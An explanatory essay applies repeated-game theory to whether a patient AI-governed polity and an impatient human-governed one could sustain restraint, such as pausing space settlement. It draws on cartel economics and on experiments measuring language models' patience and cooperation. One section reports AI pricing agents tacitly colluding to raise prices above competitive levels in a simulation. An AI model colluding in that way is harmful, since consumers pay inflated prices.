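# Cooperation between patient AI-governed and impatient human-governed polities

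## How can two powers keep a promise of restraint when nobody can enforce it?

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party prefers to keep at every date, with no outside enforcer. States rely on such agreements a good deal, since no court or police force can compel a powerful state to keep its word. Economists and political scientists have found that whether these agreements hold depends largely on patience, because a party that cares about next year has something to lose by cheating this year.

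A polity is a self-governing power, such as a state, that can make and break agreements. Some future polities might be AI-governed, with AI systems making their main decisions and perhaps giving the distant future great weight. Others might keep human governments that give it much less. Could two such polities hold each other to a shared restraint over a long series of dealings? No AI-governed polity exists today, and almost nobody who built the theory of repeated dealings had one in mind, so applying it to them is an extrapolation.

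### A pause that both sides would like to break

Some philosophers have proposed that humanity, once it is out of immediate danger of destroying itself, should put off irreversible steps such as settling other star systems until it has worked out what it wants. They call this the long reflection. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) collected its supporters' suggested durations, which range from centuries to millions of years. Even the shortest of these pauses would have to outlast many governments.

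It would also have to hold despite a strong incentive to break it. The research group Forethought points out in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. A country that grabbed resources elsewhere in the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority without any military action. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system. Forethought therefore suggests delaying space settlement through measures ranging from informal norms to outright bans, perhaps with limits that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

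Similar bargains could come up much sooner. Forethought imagines the United States pledging to limit how much generating capacity it adds each year, and China doing the same, to slow explosive AI-driven growth. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that Rodriguez and Cox describe, the two countries agree to a verified deal that delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Forethought treats agreements like the one on generating capacity as iterated prisoner's dilemmas, and a pause on settling space has the same structure.

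### The restraint game

The restraint game is played between A, an AI-governed polity, and H, a human-governed one. In each period, both choose simultaneously between restraint (holding back from a tempting action) and breach (taking it). The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better in that period by breaching, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both breach than if both show restraint. Payoffs are in arbitrary units, with A's listed first.

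| | H restrains | H breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaches** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A and H met only once, both would breach. If H restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by breaching. If H breaches, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by breaching. A does better by breaching in either case, and so does H, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by restraining. Signing an unenforceable treaty beforehand would not change these payoffs.

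Playing the game repeatedly can change the outcome, but only if there is a next round. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, warn that some games, such as nuclear war, are not repeated. A breach that seized the whole solar system at once would also leave no next round. The restraint game applies to breaches that happen gradually, such as launching a few unauthorised probes or spending a year building launchers, after which the other side is still strong enough to respond.

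### Restrain until the other side breaches

To value a long series of rounds, each party has to weigh later payoffs against present ones. The discount factor, written δ, is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it comes one period later. In the running example, A has a δ of 0.95 and H has a δ of 0.4, so a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9.5 to A today and 4 to H. If the payoff comes two periods from now, it is worth about 9 to A and 1.6 to H.

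*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) expresses the value of a stream of payoffs as a weighted average. With a discount factor of δ, the present period gets a weight of 1−δ, the next (1−δ)δ, the next (1−δ)δ², and so on. The weights add up to 1, so a payoff of 3 in every period is worth exactly 3. The present period gets 60% of the weight for H and 5% for A.

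Now let both sides follow a trigger strategy: restrain until the other breaches, then breach for ever. A party that keeps to it gets 3 in every period. A party that breaches gets 5 once, with weight 1−δ, and then 1 in every later period, which together have weight δ. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when

3 ≥ (1−δ)·5 + δ·1.

The right-hand side equals 5 − 4δ, so the condition is δ ≥ 1/2. For A, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, well below 3, so A keeps the agreement. For H, it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which is more than 3, so H breaks it. Breaking the agreement would gain either party 2 today and reduce its continuation value (what it expects from the rest of the relationship, seen from a given date) from 3 to 1. A and H differ only in how they weigh that later loss against the immediate gain.

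H would probably never get its 3.4, though, because that figure assumes that A restrains in the period when H breaches. If A knows H's discount factor, it can predict the breach and will breach as well, since 1 is better than 0. Both then get 1 from the first period on. H would much rather have 3, but A has no reason to believe any promise H makes to restrain.

Permanent breach is already the worst punishment A can threaten, because H can always secure 1 by breaching too. Something from outside the game, such as payments from A to H, might change H's calculation. Within the game, H can keep only lesser agreements. For instance, if the two took turns breaching, each would get 5 and 0 in alternate periods. A party would show restraint in the periods when it got 0 as long as its δ was at least 1/4, as H's is. But one side would be settling space in every period, so settlement would never pause.

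The threshold of 1/2 depends on these four payoffs. In general, it is the gain from a lone breach over mutual restraint (5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoffs for a lone breach and mutual breach (5 − 1). Conitzer and Oesterheld's own prisoner's dilemma is identical except that a lone breach pays 4, which lowers the threshold to 1/3. H, at 0.4, would keep that agreement. Reducing the gain from cheating can therefore make up for a lack of patience, but a small change in that gain can also break an agreement that looked sound. Conitzer and Oesterheld report simulations of players on a social network in which cooperation went suddenly from everyone to no one as conditions shifted gradually. For that reason, they call repetition a "rather brittle" solution.

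### Threats worth carrying out

A threat deters only if the other side expects it to be carried out. Game theorists capture this requirement in the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each player, that no player could gain by abandoning at any point, even after someone has cheated. The trigger strategy meets this standard when both sides are patient enough. Once each side expects the other to breach forever, its own best reply is to breach too, so carrying out the punishment is in its interest. The better-known tit for tat, in which each side copies the other's last move, fails the test, as Conitzer and Oesterheld note.

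Punishments that hurt the punisher more than the offender are harder to make credible. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which the punisher loses 2 in every period of punishment while the offender gets nothing. A player would carry out this punishment only if refusing brought a worse penalty. That penalty needs another to enforce it, and so on. When players discount the future, the series eventually fails, because the periods added by lengthening a punishment are far off and count for little.

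In the restraint game, a temporary punishment can deter a patient party. Suppose both sides respond to a breach by abandoning restraint for a fixed number of periods, then return to it. The offender gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each period of punishment. Two periods are enough to deter A, because 0.95 + 0.95² is more than 1. For H, the corresponding sum is 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on, which never exceeds 2/3, so even a permanent punishment would not deter it. Short punishments also do less damage if a false alarm triggers them. All of this assumes that each side can see what the other has done. Forethought expects spying to make a national dash for advanced AI very hard to hide, but acknowledges that a fast mover might hope to leap ahead before its rival found out.

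Fudenberg and Maskin used temporary punishments to prove a far more general result. It covers any pair of average payoffs that a two-player game can produce and that gives each player more than the other could hold it down to. If both players share a discount factor close enough to 1, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields those payoffs. This is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew the original version for years before anyone published it. In the restraint game, each side can hold the other down to 1. Patient enough players can therefore sustain 3 each, or a lopsided deal worth 4 to one side and 1.5 to the other, in which the first side breaches alone half the time and the other doesn't retaliate.

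The theorem allows a great many possible agreements and does not determine which one the players will settle on. It also assumes that both players have the same discount factor. A's is 0.95 and H's is 0.4, so the analysis from here on drops that assumption.

### What a discount factor stands for

H's leaders could have a δ of 0.4 without being short-sighted, because a discount factor can reflect the chance that the relationship will end as well as a preference for earlier benefits. If a party's preference alone would give it a δ of 0.8, and it sees a 50% chance each period that dealings will break off, it will act as if its δ were 0.4, provided that what happens afterwards does not depend on who cheated. The same applies to A. If A's preference alone would give it a δ of 0.95, but the chance of the relationship surviving each period falls below about 53%, its effective δ falls below 1/2 and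 it breaches.

Whether restraint lasts depends heavily on whether the parties know when the end will come. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed last period, both sides breach in that period, since nothing follows it. Restraint in the period before then earns no later cooperation, so they breach in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A pause on settling space could unravel in this way, however patient the parties were, if it had a known final date and a free-for-all afterwards. Forethought nonetheless recommends temporary commitments with reauthorisation clauses, which is compatible with this argument because a treaty can expire while the relationship continues. Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for definitive ones opened after five years, and those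 came into force four years later.

Fudenberg and Maskin found another way to sustain restraint when the end is fixed. If each side sees a small chance that the other is "crazy", meaning it will follow the agreement and punish breaches regardless of its interests, restraint can last through most of a long but finite series. Their result assumes players who do not discount the future at all, so it offers little direct help with H.

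δ also depends on the length of a period, which may be the most useful point for a negotiator. A period is roughly the time it takes to notice a breach and respond. If that is ten years, H's δ of 0.4 is equivalent to about 0.91 a year, a yearly discount of about 9%, while A's 0.95 is a yearly discount of about half a percent. If better monitoring cut the response time to one year, H's discount factor per period would rise to 0.91, and H would keep the agreement without any change in its values. The break-even response time is about seven and a half years. This calculation holds only if the gains from a breach build up year by year, because even a quick response comes too late when a short head start secures the whole prize.

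### A hypothetical party and a live dispute

Unlike H, A resembles no existing government. Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister in September 2025, and 39 opposition lawmakers challenged the presidential decrees related to the appointment. The Constitutional Court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, as Albanian Daily News reported in *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), but stressed that the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers. Albania remains a human-governed polity, though Diella keeps the title.

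People in the AI industry disagree about whether humans should ever hand over such powers. Madison Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, November 2026) that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

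Amodei answered in person the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Amanda Castro, Newsweek, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that he wants AI to stay subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its story. Amodei also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This distinction is a fairly good guide to where an AI-governed polity would begin, because a state could automate all its driving and drug design and still be human-governed.

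Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, believes much of the industry expects AI to take increasing control of governing bodies, whether or not that is good. He called this a "silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture and urged his audience to reject it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Even if that expectation proves right, it doesn't justify setting A's discount factor at 0.95. That number is also an assumption, and an AI-governed polity might be no more patient than its human-governed neighbours.

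## Why might AI-governed polities be more patient than human-governed ones?

The main reason to expect an AI-governed polity to be more patient than a human-governed one is that human governments lose office, while an AI system might govern indefinitely. Economists have found that the prospect of losing office does make governments less patient, but the effect is narrower than it first appears. There is much less evidence about AI governments.

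### How a patient country gets an impatient government

*Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation* (Aguiar and Amador, 2011) models a country where parties compete for power and each values public spending more while it governs. That could be because the parties disagree about what to buy, or because those in office can steer money to their supporters.

Suppose a coin toss each period decides which of two parties governs, and a party values any benefit to the country three times as much when it is in office as when it is out. The citizens have a δ of 0.95. A benefit today is worth 3 to the governing party. The same benefit next period will be worth 3 if the party wins the toss and 1 if it loses, which averages 2, or 1.9 after discounting at 0.95. The party therefore treats next period as if its δ were 1.9/3, or about 0.63. Between next period and the one after, its δ is 0.95, because it has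 the same even chance of holding office in both. Economists call this pattern present bias. In every period, the governing party prefers to start being patient in the next one.

In general, an incumbent applies this discount factor to the next period:

δ(aθ + 1 − a)/θ

θ is the value of a benefit to a party in office divided by its average value in and out of office (3/2 in the example). The incumbency advantage, a, is the chance that a party in office stays there minus the chance that a party out of office gets in. If a coin toss decides who holds office, a is zero. If incumbents kept office three times out of four, a would be 1/2 and the discount factor for next period would rise to 0.79. But the factors for the two periods after that would be 0.86 and 0.90 instead of 0.95, so the bias would start out milder but last longer. In the model, countries with a larger incumbency advantage grow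 more slowly.

Aguiar and Amador built a model to explain why some developing countries borrow and stagnate. Any government in the model can default on its foreign debts or seize investors' profits. If it does either, lenders cut it off for good and investors expect the highest possible taxes from then on, much as in the restraint game's trigger strategy. A heavily indebted government has more to gain by defaulting, so investors trust it less, and the country grows only as it pays its debts down. Governments that want to spend while they can are slow to do this. But if citizens discount at the world interest rate, investment eventually reaches its efficient level however strong the government's bias toward spending now, as long as the bias is finite, because every government weighs one distant date against another just as its citizens do.

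Something similar happens in the restraint game, which Aguiar and Amador did not consider. The coin-toss government gives the later losses from a breach weights of 0.63, 0.60, 0.57 and so on, which add up to nearly 13. H's weights add up to only 2/3 because it applies its 0.4 again at every step. The coin-toss government therefore keeps the agreement comfortably. Turnover alone would produce a government like H only if its leaders cared about nothing that happened after they left. A leader with a δ of 0.95, a 42% chance of surviving each period and no interest in what happened afterward would act as if δ were 0.4. Aguiar and Amador's version of this extreme is a dictator for life who cares nothing for later generations.

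Turnover undermines agreements more when citizens are only moderately patient. Citizens with a δ of 0.6 would keep the agreement if they decided for themselves. A government whose hold on office depends on a coin toss would be indifferent between keeping and breaching it. If that government valued benefits four times as much in office as out of office, rather than three times, it would breach.

Aguiar and Amador looked at countries with incomes of at most $10,000 a head in 1970. Over the next 34 years, the governments of the faster-growing countries tended to build up foreign assets or pay down foreign debt. This fits the model, but it doesn't measure how patient any government was. Counting changes of government wouldn't measure patience either. They cite research showing that Asia and Latin America changed governments about equally often, but that Latin America was much more likely to have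 coups and other major political breaks.

### Institutions that outlast their members

If every member of a ruling council retired on the same day, each would be tempted to cheat on that day. Expecting this, members could start cheating earlier, and the agreement could collapse. Staggered retirements prevent this because most members at any time would still lose future benefits by cheating.

*Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proves a folk theorem for organisations whose members serve staggered terms. If members serve and overlap for long enough, they can sustain approximately any outcome that benefits them all. Staggered terms also solve a problem with ordinary repeated games, where rewarding the players who punish a cheat may also benefit the cheat. In Kandori's construction, the punishers receive their reward only after the cheat has left.

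This may not help H much if a period is long. If it takes ten years to notice a breach and respond, few ministers will serve even two periods, though a party, a court or a civil service might. A government's patience could also depend on who is making the decision. Kim and Morooka (2023), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, point out that players with the same discount factor value some future payoffs differently when they are at different stages of their careers.

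Leadership turnover might even help cooperation. Conconi and Sahuguet's *Policymakers' Horizon and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* found that, in a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, cooperation is easier to sustain between leaders with limited but renewable terms than between leaders who never leave, because the wish for re-election disciplines them. An earlier version, *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, staggered the two countries' terms and found that fully efficient cooperation requires leaders who can be re-elected. If that result carries over to AI rulers, a permanent one would lack one of the incentives that keep politicians to their agreements.

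Present bias can also make governments more willing to sign treaties. Harstad and Kessler, in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, studied politicians who want future environmental policy to be sustainable but are tempted to raise consumption while they hold office. In their model, more countries sign than if politicians had consistent preferences, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. H's leaders might be similarly eager to sign a pact that binds their successors. But without an outside enforcer, the successors would keep it only if they found it worthwhile.

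### What might make an AI system patient

An AI system that was certain to govern forever would have no incumbency bias, because it would never be out of office. θ would therefore be 1, and the system would apply its own discount factor.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions run by artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could be stable enough to pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift as founders die and successors reinterpret their wishes. An AI-run institution could keep exact copies of its AI systems in many places and protect them with error correction. If a later version seemed to have drifted, the institution could restart an earlier one and compare them. This assumes that somebody can give an AI system the intended goals to begin with.

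But a stable system can still be impatient. Stability keeps A's discount factor from changing, whether it is high or low, so a system that applied a δ of 0.4 to every decision might go on doing so for a million years.

Engineers might not choose the discount factor with patience in mind. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, a discount factor below 1 keeps the total reward over an endless future finite and helps the calculations converge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that developers therefore often treat it as a tuning parameter, whereas economists take it to describe what an agent wants.

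Frequent upgrades could also give A a turnover problem of its own. Suppose a period lasts ten years, developers replace the governing system every year, and each new version has a 7% chance of abandoning the agreement. The agreement then has about a 48% chance of lasting the period, which cuts A's effective δ from 0.95 to 0.46, below the 1/2 A needs to keep restraint. If the chance at each replacement were 5%, A's effective δ would be 0.57, which is high enough to keep restraint.

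An AI-governed polity might also inherit the impatience of the people who control its AI. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning, a further round of training, as a direct way to install a chosen economic preference in a model. It estimated preferences from choices between investment portfolios, but time preferences seem adjustable too. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) altered the internal activity of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, as it answered questions about money. They could strongly shift the point at which it switched from a smaller early payment to a larger late one, in either direction. Officials facing an election could order the same kind of adjustment unless something stopped them.

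Thinking faster could make A less patient. If A discounts by its own thinking time and thinks ten times faster than its designers assumed, a decade counts as a century, and its δ for the decade falls from 0.95 to 0.60. At fourteen times the speed, it falls below 1/2. Designers could avoid this by defining A's goals in calendar years. Faster thought might also help A notice breaches sooner, which would shorten the period and raise δ again, but it wouldn't reduce the time needed to build a rocket.

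### Asking language models to wait for money

Researchers have tried to measure the patience of existing models directly, usually with questions of the kind psychologists ask people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) offered 12 models a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and an equal or smaller sum in one week. The earlier sum started at 20 cents and fell a cent at a time to 13, and each model had to say at what point it would switch to waiting. The researchers calculated a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95 from the answers.

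They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. The largest shift the test could register was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to it. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. The two reasoning models also favoured later payments when asked to act as a finance minister or as an AI, and earlier ones when asked to imagine living through a national disaster. Some of the others gave the same answer every time, while GPT-4o and a small Llama model gave inconsistent answers to identical questions.

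Newer work does find that models are more patient than people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard 27-question survey and found discount rates three to eight times lower than those of human participants. Under the usual formula for such surveys, a reward loses half its value to people when delayed by about 77 days, and to the models when delayed by more than 200. Asking models to reason step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present and an 8-billion-parameter one more patient.

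The same researchers gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline for using the money. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller payment could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, chose the larger payment about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Only frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so with a rule of thumb that failed at longer horizons.

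Some models' choices may not fit any discount factor. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra reward for waiting, and most models, including several reasoning models, did not follow the expected pattern of waiting more readily when the extra reward was larger or the delay was shorter. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) raises another difficulty, which is that a model that ignores distant consequences may give them little weight, or it may not have planned far enough ahead to consider them. The difference would matter for A, since better planning could fix the second problem without changing A's values.

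None of these numbers can be applied to treaties. A δ of 0.95 over three weeks, the most patient result possible on Mazyaki and colleagues' scale, compounds to about 0.41 over a year. Extrapolated to ten years, the survey results of Rios-Sialer and colleagues would leave a payoff with 6% to 14% of its value, which would make the models far less patient than H. That is not a credible estimate, because the survey asks about delays of at most about six months.

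### Having them play the restraint game

Repeated games are more relevant to the question. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in seven tournaments against one another and against simple programmed strategies such as tit for tat, collecting about 32,000 decisions. They told each model the chance that a match would end after each round, and that its goal was to maximise its total score. The payoffs matched those of the restraint game. Restraint could survive in the first two conditions below but not in the last.

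| Chance of ending after each round | Equivalent δ | Restraint by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Restraint by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved roughly as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini became more restrained as the expected future got shorter, and because low scorers lost their places between phases, it was eliminated from the 75% tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the gap between 2% and 96% is hard to dismiss. Upgrading to a newer model could matter nearly as much as switching to another company's model. The older Gemini 1.5 Flash showed restraint 63% of the time at a 10% chance of ending and 47% at 25%.

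Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, made about 40,000 calls to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model how it would respond to every possible outcome of the previous round, which revealed its strategy as well as its score. As the chance of the game ending rose from 1% to 50%, Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations, while Claude and Llama didn't change. Llama's consistency was reasonable because it played the trigger strategy, which remains worthwhile in this game until δ falls below 1/2, the lowest value tested. Claude was more forgiving than its own interests justified.

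Successive models from one company differed here too. When no chance of the game ending was mentioned, GPT-4o breached after anything except mutual restraint, so a single mistake would have ended cooperation for good. GPT-5 would return to restraint after both sides had breached. When the game had exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 was the only model to breach in the last, and it showed restraint in the first nine, so cooperation did not unravel as theory predicts for a known ending.

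Adding one sentence to the prompt could overturn these results. When Pal and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to almost always breaching. Four of the five models always showed restraint when told to "be a saint".

Other experiments give mixed evidence on how much the future matters to models. *CoopEval* (2026) found that changing the chance of another round barely affected cooperation in repeated games. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents were assigned a discount factor of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99 and decided whether to give up some of their own payoff to help one another. Most models, particularly reasoning models, cooperated more when the discount factor was higher. This is some evidence that a capable model can act with whatever degree of patience its instructions specify.

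### From a chatbot to a government

These game experiments tested whether a model responds sensibly to a δ set by the researchers, so they don't show what δ an AI-governed polity would have or where it would come from. The money questions do ask about the model's own preferences, but the model never receives the 20 cents, and its answer may be closer to a guess about what a person would say.

Even a reliable measurement of a model's patience would not show how patient a polity governed by that model is. The coin-toss government acts impatiently although all its citizens have a δ of 0.95, and A could do the same if rival systems or rival owners took turns controlling it. But firm rules might hold an impatient model to long-term commitments. A polity's δ depends on things that chatbot tests don't measure, namely who can change its instructions, how often it replaces its systems and whether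 each new system must keep the last one's commitments.

So the human-governed polity could be the more patient one, for example if it had strong courts and a long-lived civil service while its AI-governed neighbour replaced its rulers every year. The restraint game is symmetric, so swapping the labels would not change its results. Those results depend on how far apart the two discount factors are and whether the lower one is below the threshold.

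## Does the least patient party decide whether restraint holds?

The least patient party determines whether restraint holds if the agreement gives everyone a fixed payoff, as the restraint game does. If the parties can divide the gains unevenly, patient ones can give up part of their share to keep an impatient one in the agreement, and the outcome may depend on the average discount factor instead. Economists worked out both cases largely by studying price-fixing cartels, whose members also have no court to enforce their agreements. Applying their results to polities is again an extrapolation.

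### When each party has its own threshold

Each party in the restraint game needs a δ of at least 1/2 to keep the agreement. A has a δ of 0.95 but would keep the agreement at 0.5, and its extra patience doesn't make up for H's 0.4. In a pact among ten polities where one breach released all the others, a single member at 0.4 would breach and end restraint for everyone.

Doubt about a party's patience can undermine restraint as much as impatience can. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2014) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which neither player knows the other's δ. For cooperation, both must pass the threshold, and each must also think the other is likely enough to cooperate. That likelihood depends on what the other believes about it, and so on. How confident a player needs to be depends on its own patience. In the restraint game, suppose the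 other side will either follow the trigger strategy or always breach. Restraint is then worthwhile if the chance of the trigger strategy is at least (1−δ)/(3δ−1). For A this is less than 3%, because one wasted period matters little to it compared with a long run of cooperation. A party with a δ of 0.55, just above the threshold, would need to be about 69% sure. A human-governed polity that was barely patient enough might therefore breach because it doubted the other side.

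The least patient party doesn't always decide whether restraint holds, because some breaches are easier to hide than others. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold for two sellers that depends on how likely each is to detect the other's price cuts. Applied to the restraint game, the formula gives a party a threshold of 1/(1+ρ), where ρ is the chance that the other side notices its breach. If A noticed only half of H's breaches, H would need a δ of 2/3 instead of 1/2. A secretive polity with a δ of 0.7 would be slightly too impatient to keep the agreement if its rival noticed 40% of its breaches, while an open one with a δ of 0.6 would keep it. A is patient enough to keep the agreement unless H misses about 19 in 20 of its breaches.

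Keppo and colleagues also paired an AI agent that ignores the future with a patient one. They had copies of an open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, set prices in a simulated market and told each copy to use a δ of either 0.95 or 0. They ran each pairing ten times. Two patient sellers settled at an average of $1.80, 22% above the competitive price of $1.47. Two impatient sellers stayed at $1.47. A mixed pair averaged $1.62, 10% above the competitive price.

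In this market, a seller whose rival charges more does best by raising its own price a little, even if it cares only about today. This gave the impatient seller a reason to raise its price, although in theory the mixed pair should not have been able to collude. In the mixed run that the researchers describe in detail, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60. Under the experiment's demand formula, which the agents never saw, the most profitable immediate reply to $1.65 is about $1.55. Roughly 8 of the 13 cents that the impatient seller added to the competitive price were in its immediate interest. In the restraint game, no degree of restraint is in a party's immediate interest, since breach is always the better immediate reply.

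### When firms can divide the market

A cartel can offer an impatient member a larger share of the customers. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, worked out when this is enough to sustain collusion. In their model, n firms make the same product at the same cost, and the firm with the lowest price serves the whole market. Firms that tie for the lowest price can divide the customers however they have agreed.

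Let the whole market be worth 1 per period at the cartel's price. A firm with a share s gets s in every period if it keeps to the agreement. If it undercuts the others very slightly, it gets almost the whole 1 for one period, and then a price war leaves everyone with no profit. With the same weights as in the restraint game, the firm stays in the cartel when

s ≥ (1−δ)·1 + δ·0 = 1−δ.

Each firm therefore has a minimum share of 1−δ. The cartel can hold if all the minimum shares fit into one market:

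(1−δ₁) + (1−δ₂) + … + (1−δₙ) ≤ 1.

The left-hand side is n minus the sum of the discount factors, so the condition is that they add up to at least n−1, or average at least (n−1)/n. Two firms need an average of at least 1/2, and ten need at least 0.9.

If the firms had to split the market equally, each would get 1/n, and every firm, even the least patient, would need a discount factor δ of at least (n−1)/n. When shares can differ, only the average δ has to reach that threshold.

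Suppose one firm has a δ of 0.95 and the other has a δ of 0.1. Their minimum shares are 0.05 and 0.9, which add up to 0.95, so the cartel holds. With equal shares, the impatient firm would undercut at once.

Suppose nine firms have a δ of 0.95 and one has a δ of 0.4. The nine together need 0.45 of the market and the tenth needs 0.6. That adds up to 1.05, more than the whole market, so the cartel fails. It would hold if the firm at 0.4 were replaced with one at 0.45, if the other nine had a δ of 0.96, or if one of those nine left. Calling the impatient firm the weak link would therefore be misleading, because the failure depends on the combined share that all ten firms need.

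Obara and Zincenko prove that every equilibrium below the threshold is competitive in every period, even if market shares can change over time. Promising a firm more later in exchange for less now doesn't help, because the promises would have to keep growing every period until they exceeded the value of the whole market.

Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, had already found the same threshold for agreements that stay the same from period to period. His firms choose their shares by Nash bargaining, a standard formula for splitting the gains from a deal. Andersson (2006), in *Bargaining in Collusive Markets*, points out that, as a result, two firms whose discount factors are both above 1/2 divide the market equally, even if one is far more patient.

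### How far states resemble price-fixing firms

Dividing the gains would also make restraint hold in the restraint game. A and H earn 6 between them in each period of mutual restraint. Suppose they could split that 6 in any proportion, while a lone breach still paid 5 and mutual breach still paid 1 each. A party would need at least 5 − 4δ per period to keep the agreement, which is 3.4 for H and 1.2 for A. These minimums total 4.6, which is 1.4 less than the 6 available. They total no more than 6 whenever the average δ is at least 1/2, and the average of 0.95 and 0.4 is 0.675. A's extra patience now helps, because it lets A accept less than 3 so that H can have more.

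This requires some way of moving at least 0.4 per period from A to H. If two powers agreed to limit how much generating capacity they added each year, as Forethought imagines, they could do this by giving the impatient side a higher limit. A complete pause on settling space leaves no shares to adjust, so the parties would have to make the transfer through payments or concessions on another subject.

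Price-fixing firms also face a harsher penalty than most states would. A price war wipes out their profits, whereas a state that breaks a treaty keeps its territory, its economy and whatever it gained from the breach. If mutual breach paid 2 each instead of 1, H would need 3.8 per period and A would need 2.15, for a total of 5.95 out of the available 6. If it paid 2.5 each, together they would need more than 6, so no division would work.

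Firms in the model all gain equally from cheating, but states might not. Suppose A would get 9 instead of 5 from a lone breach, perhaps because it had better rockets. A would then need 1.4 per period instead of 1.2, and the agreement could easily survive. If H got 9 from a lone breach instead, it would need 5.8, and the agreement would fail. When the gains from cheating differ, a weighted average has to replace the simple one. A party counts for more if its payoff would fall further between a lone breach and mutual breach, so impatience is most dangerous in the party with the most to gain from cheating.

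The temptation could also change over time. *Leader-Driven Collusion* (Ortner, 2026) models a patient firm leading a cartel of less patient ones in a market whose value varies from period to period. The impatient firms need larger shares in a boom because undercutting would then bring in more. In a two-firm cartel whose market is equally likely to be worth 1 or 1.5 each period, Ortner's formula would give a firm with H's δ of 0.4 a 50% share in an ordinary period and 67% in a boom. A fixed share of 60% would be enough in a steady market but would fail in the first boom. Ortner notes that the US Steel Corporation's market share fell in booms in the early 1900s, which fits the model but doesn't show that the company was buying off impatient rivals. Negotiators who fixed H's benefits for decades would run a similar risk if a new technology suddenly made breach more lucrative.

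Agreement would be easier to sustain if a cheat could take only a limited amount. Obara and Zincenko find that when firms can't produce enough to serve the whole market, the average discount factor (δ) they need depends on the price they want to maintain. Firms may be too impatient to sustain the monopoly price but patient enough for a lower one. Keppo and colleagues also find that a lower price requires less patience. Polities that couldn't sustain a full pause might manage a looser limit, provided that a polity that broke it could seize only a small part of the prize before the others responded.

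The causes of impatience are similar in firms and governments. Obara and Zincenko suggest that firms might discount future profits differently because some pay more to borrow, some have managers who are paid according to the current share price, and some have managers who worry about being replaced. Governments also borrow at different rates, and their leaders worry about losing office.

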